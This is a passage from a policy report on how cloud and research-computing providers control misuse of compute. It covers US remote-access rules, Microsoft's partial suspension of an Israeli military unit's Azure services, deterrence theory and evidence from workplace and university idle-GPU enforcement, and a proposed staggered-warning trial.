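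The rule is based on nationality, which is easier to verify than purpose. A provider needs a licence to let a Chinese company train a model to read medical scans once the computing exceeds the limit, but not to let a Norwegian company train a hacking tool on the same machines. The US government may want this as a control on one country's access to computing, but it leaves harmful use by everyone else to the cloud provider's contract.

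The rule also works through chip shipments, so it mainly affects data centres outside the United States. Wiley concluded that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate remote access directly, with licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senators had introduced their own version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill was still before Congress in November. IAPS, a research institute, supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

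A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting would be most useful where a provider already wants to act, since a provider could lawfully choose not to report a $39 million customer it doesn't want to lose.

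| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on providers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Proposed, apparently never finalised; the order behind the training reports is revoked | Would have required identity checks and reports on foreign customers |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Withdrawn; BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 | Would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips |
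| Licence policy for chips to China, January 2026 | Law | Recipients must check customers for unauthorised remote access |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Law since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 | Licence and customer checks above 12 million TPP |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Would let BIS regulate cloud access directly |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Would allow voluntary reports |

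### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli defence unit

The best-documented case of a large cloud company enforcing its rules against a government customer involved stored phone calls and AI services, not AI training. It still shows how a provider finds out what a customer is doing.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and press reports about the war in Gaza, Microsoft published the results of a first review. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

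On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a more specific allegation, that the military intelligence unit 8200 was using Azure to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, *Palestine*, 2025). Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

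According to Smith, the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. The records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith wrote that this evidence supported elements of the Guardian's reporting. Storage bills can't show whether files contain phone calls, but a very large bill would be consistent with an allegation about millions of recordings.

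Microsoft must have had at least some of these records during its first review. In August, the new information came from journalists, whose sources could describe what the storage was for. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider that promises not to look at content depends on people who have already seen it, such as a customer's employees, its own engineers or a reporter. It can learn more from them by giving them a way to report what they know.

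On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept the ministry as a customer, and Smith told staff that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The company acted before finishing the review, on evidence that supported parts of the allegation. Bristol can likewise suspend a user on suspicion, but Microsoft could cut off one activity and leave the rest of a very large account running.

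Microsoft's withdrawal ended its own part in the surveillance, but may have only delayed the work and added the expense of moving the data. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to AWS, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's request for comment, and nobody appears to have confirmed that the data went there.

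Fialkov (2026), in *Due to the IDF surveillance storm*, reported in Hebrew that the outside investigation had ended by June 2026. According to Adelson (2026), in *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*, Microsoft then announced stricter human-rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns. The reporting channels address the weakness the two reviews exposed. The checks happen while Microsoft can still decline a contract, but a customer that intends to break the terms is unlikely to admit it then.

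### Customers who switch or split their work

Critics of provider-led enforcement rightly object that if a customer can take a forbidden use to a competitor, the first provider loses income and the public gains little. The AWS report suggests this is a practical concern. However, to move, the customer has to copy its data, rebuild its software and find enough spare GPUs, which is difficult when they are scarce. If the case has been publicized, the next provider also cannot claim that it had no reason to ask about the customer's plans.

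Splitting work across providers is harder to detect, because the customer can stay below each one's threshold. A customer using 750 chips at 40% utilisation would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. With 750 chips at each of ten data centres, the customer would need about 39 days if the sites worked together perfectly.

Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows this down. The November rule also counts linked data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work through a network as a unified whole. A customer who connected ten sites closely enough to train one model efficiently might therefore cross the limit. Morrison Foerster is already advising operators to assess whether their sites count as linked and whether to keep the affected customers' computing separate.

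Other work is easy to divide, because a company can train ten smaller models at ten sites, or run copies of a finished one, with no link between the sites. To detect this, somebody has to add up each customer's usage across providers, so Heim and colleagues recommended standard reports that authorities can combine. The providers would need to use the same identifier for each customer and agree on who counts as its parent company. Otherwise, ten subsidiaries would look like ten small customers.

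Pooled records would be worth stealing, since they would show which companies are training large models and when. The authorities could limit the harm from a theft by collecting only each customer's legal identity and its monthly compute total above a threshold. They don't need job names or power readings to notice that ten customers with modest usage share an owner.

Standards among American companies wouldn't be enough if customers could move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it. The US government has instead chosen to put pressure on other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. This pressure can work while data centres depend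 on American chips, but it gives other governments a reason to want alternatives to those chips.

### Private power over lawful work

The opposite worry is that providers will enforce too much. Smith told his staff that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. That fairly describes its legal position, but a handful of companies own much of the world's large-scale computing, and their refusal can stop research that no legislature has banned. A vague rule against harm makes refusal easier, because a provider under public pressure can usually interpret the rule to cover an unpopular customer.

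Requiring cloud providers to verify customers' training runs would also create a conflict of interest. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing to AI developers and compete with some of them, so they would learn about rivals' plans and could delay those plans with questions. Heim and colleagues acknowledged the antitrust concerns but expected a limited effect, because their scheme would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Those customers are also the provider's most serious competitors, so the threshold protects small users without removing the conflict. Separating the staff who do the checks from those who build and sell models would help more.

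A threshold addresses much of the worry about ordinary researchers, because a university group renting 16 GPUs would never have to explain its plans. But the group would still be subject to the acceptable-use policy, and it has far less bargaining power than a defence ministry. Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry and cut off only part of the service, whereas a small customer who sets off a fraud alarm may lose a whole account and be able to respond only through a form.

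Appeal rights would cost a cloud company little relative to its revenue. The quick internal review that would suit a computing centre would also work here, if the company names the clause and the evidence and keeps the customer's data intact until the review is finished. If a government ordered the action, the customer also needs a way to challenge that government, because the provider can't overrule it. When the dispute is about whether a lawful model might do harm, the provider can usually hear the customer before suspending anything.

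## Do these measures deter? Theory, experiments and field results

Sanctions work best when they prevent breaches and the provider never has to impose them. For example, a user who expects to lose access for mining cryptocurrency may decide not to start. This effect is hard to measure because usage records don't show the breaches that users decided against.

### Detection, penalty and gain

The standard model treats a potential offender as someone who compares costs with benefits. Shepherd and Mejias (2016), in *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders*, summarise the economist Gary Becker's version, in which a criminal looks for a benefit larger than the expected cost of punishment. Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *d* the chance that the provider detects and punishes it, and *F* what the penalty costs the user. The model predicts that the user will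 hold back when

*d* × *F* > *g*

Suppose the gain is $9,000, roughly what the bitcoins from the NSF-funded centres were worth at their first valuation. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty has to cost the user more than $180,000, because 5% of $180,000 is $9,000. If the chance is 50%, anything above $18,000 is enough.

A smaller penalty is enough to deter the user if the provider also takes back the gain. The user then keeps the $9,000 only if the violation goes undetected, so the condition becomes *d* × *F* > (1 − *d*) × *g*.

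| Chance of punishment | Smallest penalty that deters if the user keeps the gain | Smallest penalty that deters if the provider recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $180,000 | $171,000 |
| 15% | $60,000 | $51,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $9,000 |

Recovering the gain halves the necessary penalty when detection is likely, but makes little difference when it is rare.

No research centre can easily impose a cost of $180,000 on a postdoctoral researcher. PetaSC's sanctions for Discoverer don't include fines, so its main threat is the loss of future computing time, which is worth more to some people than to others. A student who is about to leave research has no future award to lose. But someone who would otherwise win a 10,000-hour Gateway award on the British machines, worth about $60,000 at AWS's July price, has a reason to avoid the $9,000 breach once the chance of punishment passes 15%.

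The chance of punishment is also lower than the chance that staff notice something odd. Staff have to spot the job, establish who ran it and why, and decide to act. If they manage each of these three steps half the time, *d* is 12.5% and the penalty must exceed $72,000.

Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence further. If the provider also punishes a share *f* of the users who follow the rules, a breach raises a user's risk of punishment by only *d* − *f*. With *d* at 5% and *f* at 1%, the penalty needed to deter a breach rises from $180,000 to $225,000.

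### Certainty, speed and severity

Doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty, but a provider usually does better to raise the chance. The most it can take away is permanent access, and very severe penalties can make punishment less likely. Staff hesitate to end a student's project over one unapproved job, and a PI who expects the whole group to lose its accounts has a reason not to report a breach. If a centre doubles its penalty and half as many breaches come to light as a result, the expected penalty stays the same.

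Users also act on what they think the chance of being caught is, which may be far from the true chance. Providers don't publish how many breaches they detect, so users judge from what has happened to them and their colleagues. Someone who has run three side projects without hearing from anybody will reasonably conclude that nobody checks.

A delayed penalty carries less weight with anyone who cares less about next year than about today. If a user discounts future penalties by 20% a year, one that arrives after four years, about as long as NSF took to recover its money in the bitcoin case, has 41% of the weight of an immediate one. The $18,000 penalty would have to be about $44,000 to make up for the delay. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) mentions a counter-argument from criminology, that waiting for a punishment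 may feel as bad as the punishment. That may be true of a criminal trial, but it hardly applies to a student who doesn't know that anyone has noticed the misuse.

### Breaches that a threat can't prevent

Deterrence theory assumes that users know the rule, realise they are breaking it and think about the consequences. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) want researchers to examine the theory's assumptions directly, because doing so may show where it applies in information security.

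The assumptions often don't hold on research clusters. In *Jobstats*, Plazonic, Halverson and Comi (2023) describe the software that Princeton University uses to monitor its clusters, and attribute misuse to mistakes, misunderstandings and expediency, among other causes. A slide from Plazonic and colleagues reproduces one user's reply to an automatic email warning about wasted processors. The warning led the user to a bug that had been in the job scripts for about two months, including during some resource-intensive runs. An earlier email might have helped the user find the bug sooner, which a heavier penalty would not have done.

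Ignorance has a similar remedy, since a student threatened with suspension may still not know what the project's proposal covers. Stolen accounts need a technical barrier such as two-factor login, because the thief has no allocation to lose and the penalty falls on the account's owner. For people who are sure that nobody will catch them, *d* is zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference until the provider changes that belief.

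### What employees say they would do

Much of the research on deterring computer misuse comes from ordinary workplaces. Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2024) list 53 studies from 2000 to 2022 in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an online appendix to *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees’ Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*. Of these studies, 49 used only self-reported data, only one examined whether an effect lasted, and none concerned AI training.

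*User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) is a typical example. D'Arcy and colleagues asked 269 computer users from eight companies about their intentions to misuse an employer's systems and the penalties they expected. They concluded that making users aware of security policies, training them and monitoring computers all deter misuse. They also found that the expected severity of penalties had more effect than their expected certainty, the opposite of what the argument about detection would suggest, and that the effects of expected penalties varied with a person's morality.

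In the appendix to Trang and Brendel's paper, intended misuse had a correlation of −0.33 with expected severity and −0.26 with expected certainty. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so expected severity accounted for about 11% of the differences between people's intentions and expected certainty for about 7%.

Trang and Brendel combined 35 such studies, totaling 10,547 observations, and corrected the correlations for unreliable questionnaires. They separated formal penalties, which the employer imposes, from informal ones such as losing colleagues' respect.

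| What the employee believes | Correlations combined | Average correlation with following the rules | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal penalty is likely | 33 | 0.33 | 11% |
| A formal penalty would be severe | 28 | 0.29 | 8% |
| An informal penalty is likely | 4 | 0.31 | 10% |
| An informal penalty would be severe | 4 | 0.23 | 5% |
| Punishment would be quick | 4 | 0.22 | 5% |

The average is slightly higher for certainty than for severity, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear which matters more. Too few studies measured speed to show that it is unimportant. The correlation for severity was 0.40 where the behaviour was at least partly malicious, such as unauthorised access, and 0.24 where it wasn't. If the same pattern held on a shared cluster, the threat of exclusion would do more to deter people from selling logins than to get them to close forgotten sessions.

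None of this shows that penalties change what people do. Conscientious employees may both follow the rules and assume that the company enforces them, which would produce a positive correlation without any deterrence. Trang and Brendel left out the effects of experiments that varied the threat. They found no significant difference between studies that used imaginary scenarios and studies of people's own situations at work, but both kinds relied on questionnaires, where employees have little reason to admit that they plan to break a rule.

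Other reviews and surveys differ on the size of the effect. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* reports that a meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues (2019) found medium effects, between 0.30 and 0.50, for both the certainty and severity of sanctions. It also lists a survey of university staff by Rajab and Eydgahi (2019) that found little support for deterrence theory. Of the 53, this survey is probably the closest to a research centre's users. Siponen and Vance (2010) found that sanctions had no significant effect once they accounted for the excuses people make for breaking a rule. Such excuses are easy to find on a research machine, where a user can truthfully argue that the leftover hours would have expired anyway.

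### What employees did when someone kept logs

Usage logs give better evidence, although the available studies concern personal web browsing at work. Shepherd and Mejias ran an experiment with about 200 office staff at a service company in the American Midwest. A pop-up message reminded everyone that the company's systems were for business only. A year later, a sterner message told nearly the same people that the IT department had been tracking more web activity. It also warned that the company could restrict or revoke the computing privileges of people who abused the policy, which is close to what a compute provider can threaten.

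The researchers looked at site visits between 9 and 11 on Thursday mornings and calculated the share that went to non-work sites, excluding visits they could not classify.

| Message | Before | Two days after | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reminder | 55% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Stern warning | 72% | 39% | 50% | 59% |

The mild reminder had worn off by the second Thursday. The stern warning had a larger effect, but within just over two weeks the share had recovered about 60% of the initial fall. The company had no comparison group, and each figure covers two hours of a single day. Browsing was unusually high before the stern warning, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The stern message mentioned both monitoring and a penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of certainty and severity.

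*Curbing cyberloafing* (Hensel and Kacprzak, 2021) used nine months of monitoring data on 230 employees to study what happens when an employer carries out its threat to punish personal browsing. A reminder about possible punishment had no significant effect, probably because people had already broken the rule without consequences. When the employer then punished some offenders, personal browsing fell by 41% among those it punished and by 24% among everyone else. The reduction lasted for the remaining three months of data. Among unpunished employees, it was larger for those who worked closer to the offenders in the organisation.

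This study also lacked a comparison group, and people whom an employer punishes for heavy browsing may be at an unusual peak, so their browsing might have fallen anyway. That explanation works less well for the 24% fall among their colleagues. The colleagues' response suggests that a compute provider would benefit from telling users when it enforces a rule. A short notice that staff suspended an account for mining, without the person's name, might deter more misuse than another email asking everyone to reread the policy.

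Monitoring can do lasting harm even when its benefit fades. In a field experiment without random assignment, Jiang and colleagues found that internet monitoring reduced personal browsing at first, but not four months after it began. It also reduced voluntary effort beyond a person's duties (organisational citizenship behaviour), and the drop in effort directed at the organisation persisted. Public computing centres depend on this kind of goodwill, because a colleague who reports a side project can give staff information that GPU readings don't contain.

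A lighter measure may also work. In one of the few studies in the appendix that used recorded data, Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared three features of an internet filter: blocking sites, setting quotas and asking users for confirmation. Asking for confirmation reduced personal browsing most. A scheduler could ask users to confirm the approved task when they submit a large job, which would remind honest users of the project's limits and make it harder for others to claim they misunderstood them.

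### Shared resources, and a fine that backfired

An employee who shops online on an office computer doesn't usually make colleagues wait, but someone who misuses a shared cluster can. Research on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, examines situations where one person's use leaves less for others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities which managed such resources successfully over long periods tended to have clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her principles to AI, including public computing programmes such as EuroHPC and NAIRR.

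Two of those principles are less common on research clusters: that monitors should be users or answer to them, and that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. On most of the machines described here, the operator or funder writes the rules and users accept them by logging in.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested communication and sanctions in the laboratory. Participants repeatedly chose how much to invest in a shared resource that paid less as the group overused it. When they could pay to fine one another but couldn't talk, the fines and fees used up much of what they gained from restraint. Talking alone helped considerably. Groups did best when they could talk and then chose their own system of sanctions. This supports letting a committee of cluster users help decide which jobs count as wasteful and what happens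 to people who keep running them. But the participants could see how heavily the group was using the resource, while cluster users can't see whether another project's training run is approved.

Penalties can also make conduct worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine, and late collections there about doubled. They stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

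A research centre that charged a small fee for idle GPUs could have the same problem. A user who now closes a session out of consideration for others in the queue might instead pay $3 to leave it open overnight. Workplace surveys offer some support for this concern. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, Li and colleagues (2010) found that harsh sanctions reduced the intention to comply among people who already had moderate or strong personal objections to internet abuse. An energy charge carries less risk because it is meant to make users pay for what they consume.

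### Idle GPUs: preventing waste or just ending it

Among settings where providers enforce a rule every day, university clusters are the closest to shared AI compute. Several now automatically warn users whose jobs leave GPUs idle, then cancel those jobs. A fall in total idle time wouldn't by itself show that this deters anyone, because cancelling jobs reduces idle time even if users don't change their behavior.

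Suppose users start 100 single-GPU jobs a week that would each sit idle for 12 hours, wasting 1,200 GPU-hours. If the provider cancels every idle job after two hours, the waste falls by 83%, to 200 GPU-hours, without any change in users' behaviour. If the cancellations also lead users to start only 50 such jobs, the waste falls to 100 GPU-hours. Only this further reduction could be deterrence, and some of it may be learning, because an email that explains a bug helps people who never feared a penalty.

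Princeton's tool, Job Defense Shield, can warn users and cancel their jobs. Princeton's *Automatically Cancel GPU Jobs at 0% Utilization* gives an example in which the tool warns a user after 60 and 105 minutes and cancels the job after two hours. Princeton's *Defend the Hardware* calls automatic cancellation the tool's most popular feature. In 2023, Plazonic and colleagues reported sending 17 emails a week about idle GPUs, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. They also advised sending emails sparingly, which is consistent with workplace evidence that repeated threats become less effective when no consequences follow.

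Princeton's documentation gives no before-and-after figures. It says that with automatic cancellation "no users should be able to waste significant resources", but cancellation would limit waste even if it deterred nobody. Sheinberg and colleagues still found long idle jobs at Princeton in autumn 2024, more than a year after the emails began. Without an earlier measurement, this finding can't show whether the emails had reduced the number of such jobs.

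The University of Virginia introduced its measures in two steps, which could have produced better evidence. In *User Notification and Enforcement* (2025), UVA Research Computing announced that it would send warning emails from 12 August 2025 and cancel jobs from 16 September. The rule covers jobs that don't use a GPU in their first three hours, or that stop using it for five hours in a row. Staff cancel a job only after two warnings. Users can ask for an exemption, and jobs on paid allocations are exempt automatically, which makes sense because those users already pay for idle hours.

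Any fall in idle jobs during the five weeks before 16 September, when cancellations had not yet begun, could have come from the emails or from users knowing that cancellations were coming. However, the announcement contains no results, and the start of the autumn term, when new students arrive and the mix of jobs changes, would complicate a simple comparison.

At the University of Florida, UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* sets a stricter limit of one hour. If a job reserves several GPUs and one of them is idle for that long, the whole job ends. UFIT reports that the policy helped shorten queues and get more work through the cluster, but gives no figures. Cancelling idle jobs would likely shorten queues even if users did not change their behavior.

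Florida also has the clearest evidence that users respond to the rule, though some evade it by running fake workloads so that their GPUs don't appear idle. This is easy when the threshold is 0%, because even a trivial program can raise measured utilization above it. The GPU remains unavailable to others and now uses more electricity, but a provider that counted only idle GPUs would record an improvement.

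UFIT Research Computing suspends users who fake a workload for two weeks and requires their sponsor to acknowledge the violation and take responsibility for preventing another. Repeat cases go to the student conduct office, or to a dean, department chair or personnel specialist. Users from outside the university face a permanent ban. These penalties are better targeted than a penalty for idleness would be, because faking a workload is deliberate. UFIT has not cancelled jobs on L4s, an older type of GPU, although the policy covers them. Comparing new idle jobs on L4s with those on other GPUs could show roughly how much the threat of cancellation adds to deterrence, if the two groups of users are similar.

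Harvard's FASRC uses Princeton's software but escalates more slowly. According to FASRC's *Job Defense Shield*, users get a weekly email listing their inefficient jobs and advice on fixing them. Staff contact those who don't improve. After that, FASRC may lower a user's priority in the queue, cancel jobs or ban the account. This gives users time to fix a faulty script, but a job can waste a GPU for days before the first email arrives. FASRC doesn't state how many people improve at each step.

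### Utah's automatic penalties

The University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing (CHPC) has the closest thing to before-and-after data, though it covers ordinary processors and memory. The center wanted to protect its login nodes, the shared servers where users edit files and submit jobs, because heavy programs there slow everyone down. CHPC (2016) described a script that had found such programs during testing and would now email their owners automatically. A later tool, Arbiter, also reduces the offender's share of the machine.

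Gardner, Migacz and Haymore, in *Arbiter*, explain how the tool keeps a "badness score" for each user. If *u* is the user's current consumption of processors or memory, *Q* the maximum the user may consume and *C* the level that counts as acceptable, the score changes at each check by:

- *η* × *u*/*Q*, when *u* is at or above *C*
- −*μ* × (1 − *u*/*C*), when *u* is below *C*

The constants *η* and *μ* set how fast the score rises and falls. CHPC makes it rise faster, so a short test adds little to the score but a program that keeps running pushes it to 100. Arbiter then slows the user's programs for a set time and sends an email with graphs of their usage. The sanctions are graduated, with tighter and longer limits for repeated violations. The count of past violations falls automatically over time, whereas PetaSC's misuse records have no built-in expiry.

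Users on one pair of login nodes could have at most 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and tracking began above 1 core and 4 gigabytes, according to CHPC's *Arbiter now running on redwood general Interactive nodes* (2020). The penalty takes effect within minutes and does little harm if it is a mistake, so staff can apply it far more consistently than account suspension.

After CHPC began enforcing limits in early April 2019, staff received markedly fewer alerts about high overall load, but Gardner and colleagues wrote that they couldn't yet reliably quantify Arbiter's impact. Slowing a heavy program reduces the load directly, so alerts would have fallen even if users had learned nothing. Arbiter was still restricting users 10.7 times a day on average, so many people were still breaking the limits, including new users who didn't know them. A better measure of deterrence would be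 how often users exceed the limits again after a first penalty, compared with similar users before enforcement began.

### The evidence for each kind of non-intended use

A good study would use a shared machine, record what users did, and compare people who faced a penalty with similar people who didn't. None of these studies does all three for any kind of non-intended use. The grades below cover only deterrence by penalties, not how well a provider can block or detect each use.

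| Non-intended use | Closest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Utah's alerts fell and Florida reports shorter queues, but both tools also stop the activity directly | Low |
| Work outside the approved project | Office staff reduced personal browsing after real punishments | Low, and from another setting |
| Private gain | Surveys link expected severity to better compliance where misuse is partly malicious | Very low |
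| Commercial work on research-only time | General surveys of workplace rules | Very low |
| Forbidden purposes, including forbidden AI training | No direct test among these studies | None |

Waste would rank higher if prices and rewards counted as penalties, but neither the energy charge that Kamatar and colleagues tested nor RIKEN's points scheme penalized users for breaking rules. Compliance with reporting rules is also a separate question, although the clinical-trial figures suggest that clearer duties may have an effect that looks like deterrence.

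The office studies are probably a reasonable guide to small side projects, which bring modest gains and which colleagues may regard as harmless, but they are a poor guide to large-scale private gain. An employee who reads sports news gains little, while someone who can sell thousands of GPU-hours might accept a much higher risk. The mining cases show that a few people went ahead despite possible dismissal or prosecution, but not how many others held back.

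The gap is widest for forbidden AI training. A developer that wants to train a model for weapons may gain far more than any research centre can take away, and may not want a future allocation. Under the model, deterrence would then be weak unless detection were very likely or a government added its own penalties. A graduate student curious about a dangerous capability has much more to lose, so the same warning might be enough. A provider can't use evidence on web browsing to determine which kind of user it is dealing with.

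### A trial with staggered warnings

A group of universities could test deterrence at low cost by starting warnings at different times for different projects. Idle GPUs are the best place to start because they are common and easy to measure. Princeton University's *What is Jobstats?* lists Virginia, Harvard and Yale among the institutions that already use the same monitoring software, so these universities could collect comparable data.

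Suppose 400 projects take part. For two months the software records idle GPUs without emailing anyone. Staff then divide the projects at random into four groups of 100, and each month one more group starts getting monthly warnings. Until the last group starts, researchers can compare projects that get warnings with projects still waiting for them. Holidays, deadlines and new hardware affect both sets of projects, so they can't explain a difference between the two, whereas they could at Virginia.

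Half the projects in each group should get an email that only explains the problem and how to fix it. The other half should get the same email with an added sentence about the penalty for repeated idle jobs. The deterrent effect is how much better the second version works than the first. If they work equally well, the benefit comes from information. The universities would have to enforce the penalty, since users soon learn to ignore a threat that is never carried out.

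The main measure should be the share of projects that start a new job and leave its GPUs idle for the first hour. No warning or cancellation has affected that job yet, so any change must come from what its owner learned earlier. Total idle hours would be a worse measure because a few users can account for most of them. In an example report from Princeton University, one user had 308 of the 441 idle GPU-hours listed for a week. Researchers should also track power and detailed chip activity, or they would count fake workloads like Florida's as successes.

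Everyone in a research group should receive the same version, because colleagues talk to each other. Hensel and Kacprzak found that punishment also affected people near the offender who had not been punished themselves, and a similar effect here would make the difference between the two versions look smaller than it is. After comparing the emails, the universities can introduce cancellation in the same staggered way and measure its additional effect. Job Defense Shield already has settings to exclude named users and to switch off cancellation, although Princeton University intends the second setting for testing.

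If 20% of projects sent the plain email still had an idle job in a given month and the threat reduced this to 10%, a simple comparison would need about 400 projects, 200 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Marlowe, with just over 190 research groups, would be too small by itself. Detecting a smaller effect would require more projects, but measuring the same projects every month would help.

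Unapproved work is much harder to study. If 2% of projects contain it and a threat halves that to 1%, then by the same calculation researchers would need to audit about 2,300 projects in each group to detect the change. In a more practical trial, researchers could tell a random half of PIs that staff will ask one project in ten to show what its largest jobs produced, then count how many PIs in each half ask permission to change their plans. Such requests are common enough to measure. More requests from the warned half would mean that the prospect of an audit had led PIs to disclose that their projects were drifting from the approved plans, though it would reveal little about people determined to lie.

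Even that design would fail for forbidden training, because the cases are too rare and a provider can't let one continue for the sake of an experiment. Staff could still measure the chance of detection by asking trusted researchers to run harmless jobs that imitate forbidden ones, without warning the colleagues who monitor the cluster. If the monitors found one in twenty, penalties would have to be twenty times the gain from breaking the rules, and spending money on better detection would be more realistic.
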